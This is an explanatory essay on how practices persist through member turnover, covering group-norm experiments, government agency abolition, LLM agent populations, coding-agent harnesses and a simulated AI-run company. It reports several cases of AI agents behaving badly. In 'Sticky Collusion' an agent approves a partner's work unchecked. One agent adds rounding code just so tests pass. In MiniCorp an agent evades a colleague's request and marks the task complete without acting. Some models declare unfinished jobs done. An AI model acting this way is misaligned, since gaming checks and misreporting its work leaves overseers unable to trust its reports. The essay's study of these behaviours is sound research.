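|---|---|---|
| 1st | 11.2 | 15.9 |
| 2nd | 10.6 | 13.1 |
| 4th | 9.9 | 8.2 |
| 6th | 8.2 | 7.0 |
| 8th | 7.3 | 6.5 |

The exaggeration in the 18-inch groups shrank so quickly that, from the fourth generation, their estimates were lower than those of the 12-inch groups. A single fixed rate of decay could not produce this, so the share that newcomers keep must depend partly on how odd the practice seems to them. Groups without confederates averaged about 4.75 inches over eight generations. Relative to that average, the 12-inch groups kept roughly 88% of their excess per generation and the 18-inch groups 77%.

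Each generation replaced only one of the four members, so even at 88% per generation, a complete change of members would leave about 59% of the excess. Ten complete changes, as in the licensing office, would leave about 0.5%. These rates are rough because MacNeil and Sherif ran only two groups in each condition.

### Procedures that are no harder than the alternatives

In 1971, Karl Weick and David Gilfillan asked groups of three men to choose numbers that added up to a target. Each man chose a number from 0 to 10 without talking to the others. For a target of 15, each might choose 5. At least 25 procedures could solve the problem, and the experimenters taught each group either an easy one or a complicated one. They then replaced the members one at a time for eleven generations.

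According to MacNeil and Sherif, groups had replaced the complicated procedures with easier ones by the fourth generation. The easy procedures lasted throughout the experiment, although others would have worked just as well. An arbitrary practice can therefore survive many changes of membership if nobody gains by abandoning it.

The experimenters also instructed every newcomer in the group's procedure, much like handing each new ranger a manual, but the complicated methods still did not last. The players could see whether their numbers reached the target, so they had a reason to simplify, and nobody stopped them. People seem to need an incentive or an inspector to keep following a written procedure when it takes extra work.

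Jacobs and Campbell concluded that lasting traditions must have some value of their own, because social influence could not protect an arbitrary one from constant small changes towards what people would do naturally. MacNeil and Sherif answered that awkward customs do last outside the laboratory, such as the conventions that Norman-French scribes introduced into English spelling. Someone who simplifies a spelling on her own will look ignorant to her readers, whereas a laboratory participant who lowers his estimate of the light loses nothing. MacNeil and Sherif also report that before the Second World War, enlisted American soldiers spoke to officers in the third person ("Does the lieutenant want his coffee now?"). Old soldiers taught this to the first draftees with some success, but after a year of war the custom had almost disappeared. So many newcomers had arrived from a society without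 such forms of address that the old soldiers could no longer keep correcting them.

### One person's opinion or an office's answer

In *The Role of Institutionalization in Cultural Persistence* (1977), the sociologist Lynne Zucker used the light illusion to test whether the apparent source of an estimate affects how well it survives. She attributed the same inflated judgement to another individual, a member of an organization or somebody who held an office in it. She then measured how uniformly people passed the judgement on, how well they kept to it later and how strongly they resisted attempts to change it. All three increased with the degree of institutionalization.

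Zucker (1987) later defined an institution by two features. People experience it as a rule or a fact outside themselves, and it belongs to formal structures that don't depend on particular people. In the experiment, a newcomer could therefore treat an office-holder's answer as the way the organization does things, and so had less reason to adjust it. Such a newcomer needs no reward or threat to copy the answer accurately, so the effect could be relevant even to myopic members. It's also a mild form of resistance, since nobody has to plan to defend the belief. However, participants couldn't learn from the light that an answer was wrong, whereas a fire that escapes or a target that the players miss gives people a reason to doubt the official answer.

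In an experiment published in 2003, Andrew Schotter and Barry Sopher let players leave explicit advice for their successors. Pairs of players chose between two ways of coordinating, one favouring each player, and both got nothing if they failed to coordinate. Each player took part once and was then replaced. Some successors received their predecessor's advice, some saw the record of earlier games and some had both. Conventions formed and often lasted for many generations, though they sometimes broke down. Advice supported them more than the record did, perhaps because newcomers can't tell from a list of old results what to do next.

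Each player earned a share of his successor's winnings, so the players had a financial reason to give good advice and were not myopic. A myopic component would write helpful notes only if it was rewarded for them before its own episode ended.

### Two simulations of turnover

James March's 1991 article "Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning" simulates an organization whose official beliefs are called its "code". The simulated world is a list of statements, each either true or false. Each member has a belief about a given statement or no opinion on it. In each period, members may adopt the code's belief where it differs from theirs, and the code moves towards the majority view among the members who know more than it does. Some members leave, and newcomers with fresh beliefs replace them.

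In March's simulations, organizations ended up more accurate when their members conformed slowly, because the code could learn from the members' disagreements before those disagreements disappeared. Suppose a newcomer is right about something and the code is wrong. If she has a 90% chance of adopting the code's belief in each period, she has only a 1% chance of still disagreeing after two periods. If her chance of adopting it is 10%, her chance of still disagreeing is 81%.

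Rapid conformity produces stability instead. Everyone soon adopts the code's beliefs, including the mistaken ones, and if nobody leaves, nothing in the model can then correct them. When March also let the world change, an organization without turnover gradually became less accurate, while moderate turnover kept introducing disagreements that could correct the code. The newcomers usually knew less than the people they replaced, but they helped because they knew different things.

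"Keeping the Faith", published the same year by J. Richard Harrison and Glenn Carroll, simulates an organization whose management wants to preserve its culture. The organization tries to recruit people who fit the culture, managers and colleagues influence them after they arrive, and people who fit badly are more likely to leave. Harrison and Carroll found that the culture could remain stable despite heavy turnover.

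A simplified example shows why. Each member's fit is a number from 0 to 1. A quarter of the staff leave every year, and their replacements average 0.4. During the year, socialization closes half the gap between each member's fit and 1. The staff average then settles at 0.88. If half the staff leave every year instead, it falls only to 0.80. With a quarter leaving, better recruits who average 0.6 would raise it from 0.88 to 0.92. Without any socialization, the average would drift down to 0.4, because eventually all the staff would be replacements whose fit hadn't changed since they arrived.

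The culture in this example lasts because socialization always moves members toward the same target, which somebody has to maintain. In the Forest Service, headquarters maintained it. March's code depends less on a fixed group of people, but it can preserve an error as reliably as it preserves a sound policy.

### Conventions among copies of a language model

Researchers can run similar experiments with language models as members, giving them little memory and a very local aim. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, created groups of 24 agents that all ran on the same model. The program repeatedly paired two agents at random, and each had to name a letter from a list of ten. Each agent gained 100 points for a match and lost 50 for a mismatch. Agents had instructions to maximize their own points and saw only their own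 last five interactions. The instructions didn't mention the larger group.

With three of the four models tested, the whole group agreed on one letter within about fifteen rounds. The fourth, an older model, took longer. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement. Soon no agent had any record of the interactions that produced the convention, yet the population kept following it.

The convention is stable, unlike the fading light estimate, because an agent that departs from it loses points in that same interaction. In a test of one model with two letters, agents that had just failed to match their partner switched letters 97.3% of the time, and those that had succeeded repeated their choice 99.4% of the time. A newcomer with an empty memory would therefore probably conform after a single mistake, without any concern for the future. Ashery and colleagues did not replace any agents, so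 this is a prediction from their results.

They did add committed agents, which always named a rival letter. Earlier experiments with people had suggested that a committed minority of about 25% could overturn a convention. Among the language models, the share needed ranged from 2% (about one agent in 48) to 67%, depending on the model and the letter the group already used.

Later studies make these results look less general. Ashery and colleagues let any agent meet any other. When agents could interact only with neighbours in a network, *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (2026) found that the number of rival conventions fell quickly, but only a minority of runs settled on a single one in the early rounds. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) found conventions in ten of twelve model populations, but the models were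 poor guides to what happens later in human groups. In games where players contribute to a common fund, paying to punish those who give little raises contributions among humans, but it lowered them in four of the nine models for which the study could make the comparison.

Agreement also doesn't prove that agents think they ought to follow a rule. *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) points out that a population may act alike through imitation, or because each agent expects to benefit. This may not matter much for persistence, since Ashery and colleagues' agents needed only the points. It would matter for predicting whether the practice would stop if somebody removed the points.

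### Replaced agents and inherited notes

Some work from 2026 does replace agents, and what newcomers inherit makes a large difference. In *Sticky Collusion* (2026), one agent had learned to approve its partner's work without checking it. After a newcomer replaced the partner, the agent still did this in 73% of its verdicts. The newcomer, which had no memory of the habit, never did it in 146 verdicts. *GlossoGen* (2026) let teams develop their own language for 14 rounds, then swapped in a new agent that had some of the team's history. Some languages passed to newcomers much more successfully than others.

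A group can lose information when its members pass on only written notes, just as the light estimates lost their exaggeration. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) compared one agent that kept its experience with a chain of agents that each left a short note for the next. The chain of eight agents got only as far as the single agent did in about four periods of the same work. All six models tested lost something at the handover.

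Most of the loss came from writing each note from the previous one. Replacing the agent did not cause it, and the limit on a note's length caused only part of it. When the agent writing the note could read the full record, it recovered most of the lost information. The record provides the correction that copying lacked in the earlier calculation. A system that keeps its original records can therefore preserve knowledge through many more replacements than one that keeps only its latest summary.

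*Communication Shapes Collective Inference in Self-Adapting LLM Societies* (2026) tracked inherited notes for longer. Its agents played Mafia, a party game in which townspeople try to vote out a secret minority hidden among them. The agents rewrote their strategy notes after every game and passed them on for up to 60 generations, and nobody selected the better notes. Voting accuracy fluctuated around a level that depended on the communication rules. These rules affected accuracy more than the number of generations did.

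Selection can have a much stronger effect. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026), new agents inherited slightly altered instructions from existing ones. When the market favoured agents that used less text, the final population descended from a single founder in eight of ten runs, compared with none of the ten neutral comparison runs. This is population selection in the report's sense, because the agents did not need to intend their own line's success.

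The content of its notes can influence whether an organization keeps its direction. *Frontier Autolab* (2026) simulated four firms over fifty years of technological change, with a written "playbook" as each firm's only memory apart from its current business records. Three firms accumulated lessons about particular markets and reinvented themselves whenever the technology changed. The fourth recorded fifteen lessons about how to test an idea, such as finding a paying customer first. It kept one name through six eras, and each of its three changes of business built on the method it already used. The fourth firm may have had less need to start again because a general procedure stays usable when a market changes, but four firms are too few to show that the playbooks caused the difference.

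Other studies describe records that agents treat as rules. In *SCARCE* (2026), one coding agent in a group proposed breaking ties over tasks by task number. Another later cited this as the established rule, much as happened with conventions on the OpenAI agents' message board in July 2026. Citing a rule without an owner resembles Zucker's office condition. *Relic* (2026) uses the same idea to define a persistent organization as one whose rules and responsibilities are kept outside its members' memories and can stay in force when members change.

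It is still unclear how far stored memory can replace a particular member. *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026) swapped some agents' memories and conversation histories but kept their assigned personalities in place. The agents' later behaviour tended to follow the imported memories. The experiment covered only six agents' places in one simulated world, so the result may not hold elsewhere.

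### What a shared model changes

The newcomers in the human experiments differed from one another, whereas each of Ashery and colleagues' populations ran on copies of one model. Every newcomer in such a population starts with the same tendencies as the member it replaces, which affects how long a practice lasts. If the model tends towards a practice, the practice can return even after every note about it has disappeared, without anyone having to recruit newcomers who fit. A practice that the model tends away from resembles the planted light estimate and needs records or incentives to survive.

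These tendencies can be hard to find by testing one agent. In Ashery and colleagues' two-letter game, agents running on Meta's Llama 3.1 initially chose Q and M about equally often. But after an agent had played M while its partner played Q, and then Q while its partner played M, it chose M next 85% of the time. With the letters reversed, it chose Q only 45% of the time. Differences like this one built up as the agents interacted. Even when every agent started out agreeing on Q, the population drifted to M without any committed agents pushing it.

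Other work suggests that the choice of model matters. In a 2024 experiment by Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes, the most successful agents survived and passed their strategies to newcomers over ten generations. Under the same procedure, cooperation grew in populations that ran on one model but not in those that ran on others. *Belief Coevolution in a Social Network* (2026) mixed different models and found that the make-up of the population was the main influence on collective agreement. The agents' assigned roles and network positions affected individual changes of belief more than the overall result.

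A shared model may also remove one benefit of turnover. In March's simulation, newcomers improved the code because they brought beliefs that it lacked. A fresh copy of the same model will often repeat its predecessor's mistake, so swapping one copy for another may correct nothing. But the people in charge can change every member's starting tendencies at once by changing the model, which the Forest Service could not do with its rangers. Practices that depended on the old model's tendencies should then fade, unless the notes, the incentives or the new model's own tendencies restore them.

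## How often government agencies are abolished

Studies have found that anywhere from 15% to 75% of government agencies were abolished, depending largely on which agencies the researchers followed. Many political scientists believed that established agencies hardly ever die. Theodore Lowi wrote in 1979 that an agency's resources favour its survival, and that the longer it has lasted, the more likely it is to continue. Cases like the March of Dimes, the US Forest Service and Philip Morris, which all still exist, can give the same impression of established organizations in general.

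### Counts that disagree

*Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (Kaufman, 1976) compared the US federal agencies that existed in 1923 with those that existed in 1973. Of the 175 agencies on the earlier list, 148 were still operating in 1973 and 27, about 15%, no longer existed.

Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, used the government's official manual to list 426 agencies created between 1946 and 1997, and found that 251 of them had ended by the close of 1997. That is 59%, the figure given in The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*, although Lewis reports it as 62%. Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, corrected the list and left out agencies that the government had always intended to be temporary. Of the remaining 398, 227 had ended, or 57%.

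Much of the disagreement comes from agencies that Kaufman's method could not detect. If the government had opened an office in 1934 to find work for the unemployed and closed it in 1943, the office would appear on neither his 1923 list nor his 1973 list, so its death would not count. Lewis makes this objection, and his own summary of Kaufman illustrates it. He compares the 27 deaths with a total of 421 agencies, which must include 246 that existed in 1973 but not in 1923. Those 246 could not have added to the deaths, because they all still existed in 1973.

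Kaufman also studied only agencies that had already lasted until 1923 and were inside the executive departments. Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen (2010), in *The Life and Death of Public Organizations*, point out that these agencies largely performed core functions of the state, and that Kaufman readily admitted a bias towards continuity. They studied a much less settled group, the 63 federal organizations that began in Franklin Roosevelt's first term, during the Depression. Only 16 still existed in 2007. Of the 63, 19 lasted five years or less and 20 lasted at least 50.

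The percentages cover different lengths of time, so a yearly rate is a fairer comparison. It divides the number of deaths by the combined years the agencies existed during the study period.

| Study | Agencies followed | Ended | Approximate deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaufman | 175 that existed in 1923, until 1973 | 27 (15%) | 0.3% |
| Lewis | 426 created from 1946 to 1997, until 1997 | 251 (59%) | 3.8% |
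| Carpenter and Lewis | 398 from a corrected version of the same list | 227 (57%) | 3.6% |
| Boin and colleagues | 63 created from 1933 to 1936, until 2007 | 47 (75%) | 2.5% |

The New Deal organizations have the highest share of deaths but not the highest yearly death rate, because Boin and colleagues followed them for more than seventy years. Lewis's rate of 3.8% a year is more than ten times Kaufman's. At that rate, only about 14% of agencies would last fifty years, compared with 85% of those on Kaufman's first list.

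Less evidence comes from other countries, and American agencies may be unusual. Glor (2013) reviewed 33 studies of how often organizations die and found the highest average rates in the US federal government, ahead of private firms. A 2014 study of British agencies by Katharine Dommett and Chris Skelcher found that an agency's strategy for defending itself made a difference when ministers threatened to close it, even though the government in a parliamentary system normally controls the legislature and so might be expected to close agencies more easily.

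### What counts as a death

In 1995 Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated railways and other transport, and created the Surface Transportation Board to do its remaining work. Lewis counts an agency as abolished if it disappeared with all its functions, or if its name, location and functions all changed. In the second case, some staff may continue doing similar work. He doesn't count agencies that were only renamed or were moved whole into a larger one.

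Boin and colleagues also count an agency as dead if it merged with another or split in two. Suppose one of three bureaus closes and dismisses its staff, and the other two combine under a new name. By their rule, three organizations have died and one has been born, even though the public has lost only the services of the bureau that closed.

The survival of an agency's function is often more relevant than the survival of the agency to whether a policy can outlast the people who carry it out. Lewis says that the federal government rarely gives up an activity once a law has authorized it, and that it usually transfers the work when it closes an agency. His 59% therefore overstates how often the work stopped. A policy can continue after its agency closes, and it can also change completely while the agency survives.

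### How the risk changes with age

Lowi's claim implies that an agency is most likely to be abolished just after its creation and becomes safer every year, as it gains allies among the people it serves. Other political scientists had reason to expect the opposite, because the politicians who create an agency are usually still in power in its first years and can protect it, but their coalition eventually breaks up.

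Carpenter and Lewis proposed a third pattern, in which an agency's risk of being abolished rises for the first few years and then falls. They based it on how politicians learn. News about an agency's performance is rare and usually bad, such as a scandal or a failed inspection. Because closing an agency is expensive and hard to reverse, politicians who have just created one will wait for more evidence. After a few years, enough may have gone wrong to justify closing it. If many years pass without a serious failure, politicians become more confident in the agency.

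Of the three patterns compared, the records best fit the one in which an agency's chance of closing in a given year, if it had survived until then, started low, peaked at around five years and then declined. The exact age is uncertain because one of the more flexible models could not distinguish a peak at two years from a peak at five. Closures were also less likely when the government had a large deficit, although politicians often justify them as a way to save money. Closing an agency costs money at first, for severance pay, relocation and new arrangements for the work.

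However, the falling risk among older agencies doesn't prove that any of them became safer with age. If some agencies are fragile from the start and others are robust, the fragile ones will mostly close early. The average risk then falls because a larger share of the remaining agencies is robust.

### Inertia as a result of selection

Michael Hannan and John Freeman built a theory of organizations on this kind of sorting in their 1984 article "Structural Inertia and Organizational Change". Their argument has four steps:

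1. Customers, courts and legislators favour organizations that perform reliably and can account for what they did. People prefer a bank that handles every withdrawal in the same way and can show why it refused a loan.
2. An organization can do this only if it can repeat today's work tomorrow. It therefore needs reproducible routines, which it gets from formal goals and standard procedures.
3. The things that make a routine reproducible also make it hard to change. The bank has trained its staff, printed its forms and written its contracts around the existing way of granting loans. During a reorganization it becomes less reliable, which raises the risk that it will fail.
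4. Organizations with reproducible routines therefore survive more often, and over time the remaining population consists increasingly of organizations that are hard to change.

This is a detailed version of population selection, so nobody has to want the organization to survive. Hannan and Freeman call the resulting resistance to change structural inertia. They accept that organizations may change often, and sometimes radically, but argue that these changes are usually too slow or too badly informed to keep up with events, so a population adapts mainly when new organizations replace old ones.

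Suppose that 10 out of 100 units have a routine that gives them a 95% chance of surviving each round, while the other 90 have an 80% chance. After ten rounds, about 6 of the first group remain (10 × 0.95¹⁰) and about 9.7 of the second (90 × 0.80¹⁰). The routine's share has risen from 10% to about 38%, although no other unit adopted it and fewer units have it than at the start. After twenty rounds, the share is about 78%. The units could be firms, offices, or prompts that a developer keeps or discards.

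The example also produces a falling death rate like the one Carpenter and Lewis found among older agencies. In the first round, 18.5% of the units are expected to disappear. By the eleventh, the rate is 14.3%, even though each unit's own risk has not changed.

The routine's share depends on where new units come from. If newcomers replace every unit that disappears, and only 10% of newcomers have the routine, its share never rises above about 31%. If newcomers instead copy survivors at random, the share keeps growing towards 100%. *The evolution of inertia* (Hannan, Pòlos and Carroll, 2004) proves more generally that, in its model of a closed population (one with no newcomers), median inertia rises over time.

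The theory's third step is the easiest to challenge. In Kelly and Amburgey's (1991) account, inertia makes organizations less likely to attempt major change, and attempting it makes them more likely to fail. If major change is harmless or helpful, selection will not favour inertia. Most of the evidence for the theory comes from private organizations, so *Does organizational adaptation really matter?* (Boin, Kofman and colleagues, 2016) tested it on 142 independent US agencies between 1933 and 2011, 74 of which ended.

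The study treated each addition to or removal from an agency's official statement of purpose as a sign of adaptation. Forty-two agencies never changed their purpose, and thirteen changed it at least twenty times. Agencies that changed it on their own initiative, a year or two before the legislature intervened, were more likely to close, which supports the theory's warning about change. But agencies that stayed the same were not significantly more likely to survive, which counts against the theory's central prediction.

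An agency in trouble might also rewrite its purpose to save itself, in which case the danger would have caused the change rather than resulted from it. At least one organization, the March of Dimes, voluntarily chose a new purpose and survived.

According to Boin and colleagues, agencies seem to have been safest when they changed in response to the legislature. If so, selection among public agencies can favour compliance, depending on what the people who decide their fate reward. A legislature that closes agencies for disobeying it will be left with more obedient ones, even if no agency plans for its own survival.

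### Why old organizations are poor evidence

Lewis suggests that agencies seem immortal partly because people remember the ones that still exist. Few Americans have heard of the Grain Futures Administration, the US Railroad Administration or the US Shipping Board, all of which the government closed. This is survivorship bias, the error of judging a whole group by the members that lasted.

The bias affects explanations as well as counts. Suppose the government creates 1,000 agencies and each has a 5% chance of closing every year, whatever it does. After fifty years about 77 will remain. If half of the agencies hold a staff meeting every Monday, about 38 of the survivors will too. Their managers may credit the meetings for their agencies' long lives. A researcher could discover the mistake only by checking the roughly 923 agencies that had closed, about half of which also held Monday meetings.

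The Forest Service's manual and transfers may explain why its rangers acted alike, but they may not explain why the agency survived, since agencies that closed may also have had thick manuals and loyal staff. The New Deal study offers better evidence about survival because it includes organizations that closed. It found that those Congress had created by law lasted about 37 years on average, and the rest about 23. The law itself may not account for the whole difference, because agencies with a legal basis may also have had more important work.

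### When somebody tries to close an agency

Lewis found that an agency's yearly risk of being abolished rose by about 67% when the president was from a different party than the president in office when it was created. If control of both the presidency and Congress had passed from one party to the other, the risk more than tripled, so a yearly risk of 3% would become about 10%. Agencies that Congress had created by law were roughly half as likely to be abolished as those the executive had created on its own.

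Political allies also close agencies. A Democratic president and Congress abolished 83% of the New Deal organizations that ended, although Democrats had founded all of them. Many of these closures were probably unremarkable. The eight organizations set up for emergency relief, for example, lasted an average of eight years.

The US Bureau of Mines was founded in the early twentieth century and survived the creation in 1973 of a rival agency with the same mission. In 1995 a new Republican majority in Congress denied it funding. The bureau could do little to save itself, and within three months it had closed and more than 1,200 employees had lost their jobs.

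Political support can help an agency survive. *Policy Networks and the US Congressional Efforts to Terminate* (2012) compares four agencies that Congress tried to close in the 1980s and 1990s. Congress abolished three, including the Interstate Commerce Commission, but the National Endowment for the Arts survived, which the article attributes partly to an active network of outside supporters. Paul Light, a professor of public service, said in Government Executive's *Flattening Government* (2011) that every program has come from Congress, and that plans to combine programs bring out their "mothers and fathers in great distress".

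Sunset laws are meant to make closing an agency less dependent on a determined opponent. Under such a law, an agency ends on a fixed date unless the legislature votes to renew it. Its defenders must pass a bill to keep it instead of just blocking a bill to abolish it, so legislative deadlock, which usually protects an agency, closes it. Texas has reviewed its agencies this way since the late 1970s.

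The Cato Institute complains that the federal government has no regular procedure of this kind, but some agencies have had closing dates. Eleven of the New Deal organizations did, and they lasted about 22 years on average, compared with 30 for the others. The 22-year average suggests that legislators often renewed them. However, eleven organizations are too few to show what the closing dates accomplished, and the two groups also differed in other ways.

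### USAID and Voice of America

In early 2025 the Trump administration froze the funding of the US Agency for International Development (USAID), which managed most American foreign aid, and put its leaders on leave. It also planned to remove all but a small fraction of the staff. Unions sued, arguing in part that only Congress could eliminate the agency. According to TRT World's *Judge allows Trump administration to move forward with USAID layoffs*, Judge Carl Nichols allowed the removals to proceed. He reasoned that the agency was "still standing", so the employees' complaints were about their jobs and belonged in the system for federal employment disputes. In July 2025 the State Department took over the remaining aid programs.

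Lawsuits over USAID have continued after the agency's work ended. *Trump Admin Can't Dodge Claims Over Slashed Foreign Aid* (Dreid, 2026) reports that in September 2026 a judge dismissed three claims in a lawsuit over the mass cancellation of aid grants and contracts but let fifteen go forward. All seven legal arguments failed in a suit by dismissed staff with 43 years of service and no disciplinary record, according to *Judge throws out fired USAID diversity workers’ case despite ‘no good reason’* (Santiago, 2026).

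USAID also shows a weakness in the counts. Carpenter and Lewis recorded when an agency legally ended and left out cases in which it had lost its money or staff but still existed on paper. They thought such cases were rare and often led to formal closure anyway. For the people who relied on USAID's programs, though, the important date was when the work stopped.

The administration used similar methods against Voice of America, the government's international broadcaster. In March 2025 Kari Lake, whom Trump had picked to run it, put its whole workforce on leave. By early 2026 it was broadcasting in six languages, down from 49, according to NPR's *Judge orders 1,000 Voice of America staffers back to work* (2026).

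That March, Judge Royce Lamberth ruled that Lake had run the parent agency unlawfully and that the mass layoffs were void. Ten days later he ordered the return of the employees still on leave. They numbered 1,042 out of 1,147, according to the Associated Press' *Judge orders restoration of Voice of America* (2026). Lake had said she would appeal. Stelter (2026) notes in *Judge says Kari Lake unlawfully ran USAGM, voids Voice of America layoffs* that Congress had also given the parent agency half a billion dollars more than she had requested.

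Voice of America's employees did resist, and its White House bureau chief was among those who sued, but they could not stop the broadcaster from going nearly silent for a year. They won in court because the law limited who could run the agency and because Lake had ignored what Congress intended when it provided the money. The staff of the Bureau of Mines could not have made the second argument, because Congress had cut off their funding.

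## Coding agents that start each session without memory

An office rarely replaces all its staff at once, so a newcomer can usually find somebody who knows how things work, but an AI coding agent on a long project may have nobody to ask. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at a time, called its context window, so a project that doesn't fit has to continue in new sessions. *Effective harnesses for long-running agents*, a November 2025 post by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, compares these sessions to engineers working in shifts who remember nothing of the previous shift.

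A harness is the software that starts a model's sessions, gives the model instructions and connects it to tools. The harness in the post has each session leave files for the next, so that many sessions can build one application.

### One feature per session

Suppose a user asks for a copy of the claude.ai chat website. In the first session, the agent mainly prepares the project for later sessions. It expands the request into a list of more than 200 features, such as being able to start a new chat, send a question and see an answer. Each feature has steps for checking it and is initially marked as failing. The agent also writes a script that starts the application, creates a file for recording progress, and saves a first version of the project in Git, which keeps a history of saved versions.

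Prabaker and Wilson (2026), in *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)*, a talk by two Anthropic employees, describe what each later session does:

1. It finds the project folder and reads the progress file.
2. It runs the setup script and a quick test, to make sure that the application still works.
3. It picks exactly one feature that is still failing.
4. It builds the feature and tries it in a web browser.
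5. If the feature works, it saves the code and marks the feature as passing.
6. It ends, and if any features are unfinished, another session begins.

If each session finishes one feature, a list of 200 takes 200 sessions. The agent in each session doesn't need to aim at finishing the other 199 features, because each session's task includes testing the work and recording the result.

### What happens without the files

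Anthropic found two common failures when Claude Opus 4.5 worked through a series of sessions with only a brief request. Early on, the model would try to build the whole application at once and run out of context with a feature half finished and undocumented. In the next session, it had to guess what had happened and spent a lot of time getting the basic application to work again. Automatic summaries of the earlier work were not always clear enough to prevent this. Later in a project, the model would see how much had already been built and prematurely declare the job done.

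The feature list helps with both problems. It gives each session a small piece of work, and it shows a late session that, say, 80 features are still failing. Without the list, the project tended to stop early, so its persistence depends on a file the designers added for this purpose. Prabaker and Wilson also describe a plugin for Anthropic's coding program that has a similar effect within a single session. If the model tries to stop before finishing the task, the plugin sends it back to work, up to a maximum number of rounds.

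The evidence for these designs comes mostly from the company that sells the models. In a later post, an engineer at Anthropic asked both a single agent and an elaborate harness to build a program for making retro video games. The single agent produced a game whose characters appeared but didn't respond to the keyboard, while the harness produced one the engineer could play, at more than twenty times the cost. The comparison covers only one request, and it doesn't isolate the effect of the files because the harness also had separate agents for planning and testing.

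### Who can change the aim

The feature list records the project's long-run aim. The user supplies a sentence or two, the first session turns it into hundreds of requirements, and later sessions carry them out. Any session can edit the list, because it has to update the entry for the feature it has finished. Anthropic's team chose JSON, a strict data format, because its models were less likely to overwrite a JSON file than an ordinary text document. But as Prabaker and Wilson make clear, the format doesn't stop a session from deleting or rewriting features. The Forest Service's rangers, by contrast, followed a manual that headquarters controlled.

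Later sessions have also followed the list too closely. Wilson recalled that the first session could list hundreds of features, and later sessions then had to carry out its mistaken design decisions. A later harness therefore has a planning agent describe the product only in general terms. The agent that builds each part then agrees with a separate testing agent on what would count as finished. Both regularly receive the original plan for reference, and the planner doesn't keep rewriting it.

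Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a service that protects the project's history better. It logs everything that happens in a session, and the harness can add to the log but not rewrite it. The log is stored outside the harness, so if the harness crashes, a new one can read the log and continue from the last event. This protects the record of past work, but it doesn't improve the plan if the plan is bad.

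### A rule written for an earlier model

The same post gives a small example of a rule that outlasted its reason. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish tasks too early as it approached the limit of its context window, a habit some developers call "context anxiety". Anthropic's engineers added resets to the harness, which cleared the context window and started a fresh agent with a structured note about the state of the work. When they used the same harness with the newer Claude Opus 4.5, the habit was gone, and the post describes the resets as "dead weight".

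This is a very pure example of written procedure. The harness applied the rule automatically, so the new model did not have to accept it, learn it from a colleague or gain anything from following it. Each reset also added delay and extra text for the model to process.

It was also easier to correct than the 10 a.m. rule. The engineers knew why they had added the resets and could test the system without them, and nobody's career depended on keeping them. Even so, the engineer who wrote the later Anthropic post found it hard to tell which other parts of the harness still mattered. He first removed many at once and could not match the original performance, then removed one at a time and checked the result. With Claude Opus 4.6, he could drop the division of the work into short stages, but the planning agent remained useful.

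The people involved have already given different dates for the change. In the talk, Prabaker attributed the habit to Opus 4.5 and said it disappeared with Opus 4.6, one model later than in Anthropic's posts. This may be a slip, but it shows how quickly the history of a rule can become uncertain when people rely on memory.

A rule would be harder to remove if nobody remembered its purpose. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping the Anthropomorphic Trap*, imagine an agent that finds one part of a program uses decimals where another uses whole numbers. It adds odd rounding code so that the tests pass. Months later, another agent finds the code, mistakes it for an essential requirement and builds a more complicated patch around it.

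They propose giving each patch a weight that fades once the original problem has gone. The weight after time t would be its starting value multiplied by e to the power −λt, where λ sets the speed of fading. With λ at 0.1 per week, the weight would fall to 37% of its starting value after ten weeks and 5% after thirty, and an agent could then remove the patch. A safeguard against a rare fault might also fade during a long period without that fault, so the method would need to protect rules that are seldom used but still important.

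### A simulated company

A company must divide its work among people with different powers, as well as pass it from one shift to the next. *MiniCorp* (Zeng, Dai and colleagues, 2026) simulated an online retailer in which every employee was an AI agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Simulated customers, suppliers and competitors responded to what the company did. Each agent held one role for the whole run, such as managing supplies or advertising. All the agents saw the same business data, but each could propose only certain kinds of decision. A chief executive agent accepted or rejected the proposals, and accepted decisions took effect the following week.

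The researchers gave the agents no procedures or deadlines, yet much of the work carried over from week to week, as it would in an office. Of 30,248 recorded items of work, 58% were unfinished from the week before, 31% came from colleagues' messages, and only 11% came from an agent's own plan for the week.

Most of the busiest channels ran to or from the chief executive. The exception was the channel between quality engineering and supply, which exchanged work directly 1,299 times. The quality engineer could detect a defective batch, but only the supply lead could put it on hold, so the two had to deal with each other constantly. The researchers had created the need for this contact by giving the knowledge and the authority to different agents, but they had not told the agents to bypass the reporting line.

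Zeng and colleagues tested whether the company could respond to trouble by setting up ten situations and running each one twice for eight simulated weeks. Across the 20 runs, the agents exchanged 15,970 messages, or about 800 a run. The company took the needed action in 11 runs and part of it in another four. In one success, six products were off sale despite being in stock. The supply lead noticed but could not put them back on sale, so it wrote to the demand lead, which could. But when the researchers gave the company four urgent problems at once, the agents passed a wrong priority to one another and worked on the most conspicuous problem instead of the most damaging one.

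The most relevant result for directedness comes from a separate pair of 26-week runs with the same starting conditions. In one, the researchers told the chief executive, advertising lead and finance lead to accept early losses on advertising in order to learn about the market and build future sales. The company in the other run got no such guidance.

| | With long-term guidance | Without it |
|---|---|---|
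| Advertising over 26 weeks | about $1,700 | about $50 |
| Revenue | about $31,000 | less than $200 |
| Gross profit after advertising | $1,913 | −$7 |

The profit figures leave out refunds, written-off stock and overheads, and a single pair of runs can't show how much of the difference was luck. But the difference in spending is large and in the direction you would expect from the instructions. The company took a longer view because people had written instructions to do so for three of its agents. The agents found some of the methods themselves. In week 11 of the guided run, one agent noticed which search phrases led to sales and added them to a charger's title. Weekly sales of the charger rose from 91 to 189 at the same price.

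Zeng and colleagues also report what they call evasive behaviour. The supply lead found 19 products still on sale with no stock and asked the demand lead to pause them. The demand lead sent detailed replies that never addressed the request, then marked the task complete without pausing anything. A manager who saw only the completed task would have thought the problem was solved.

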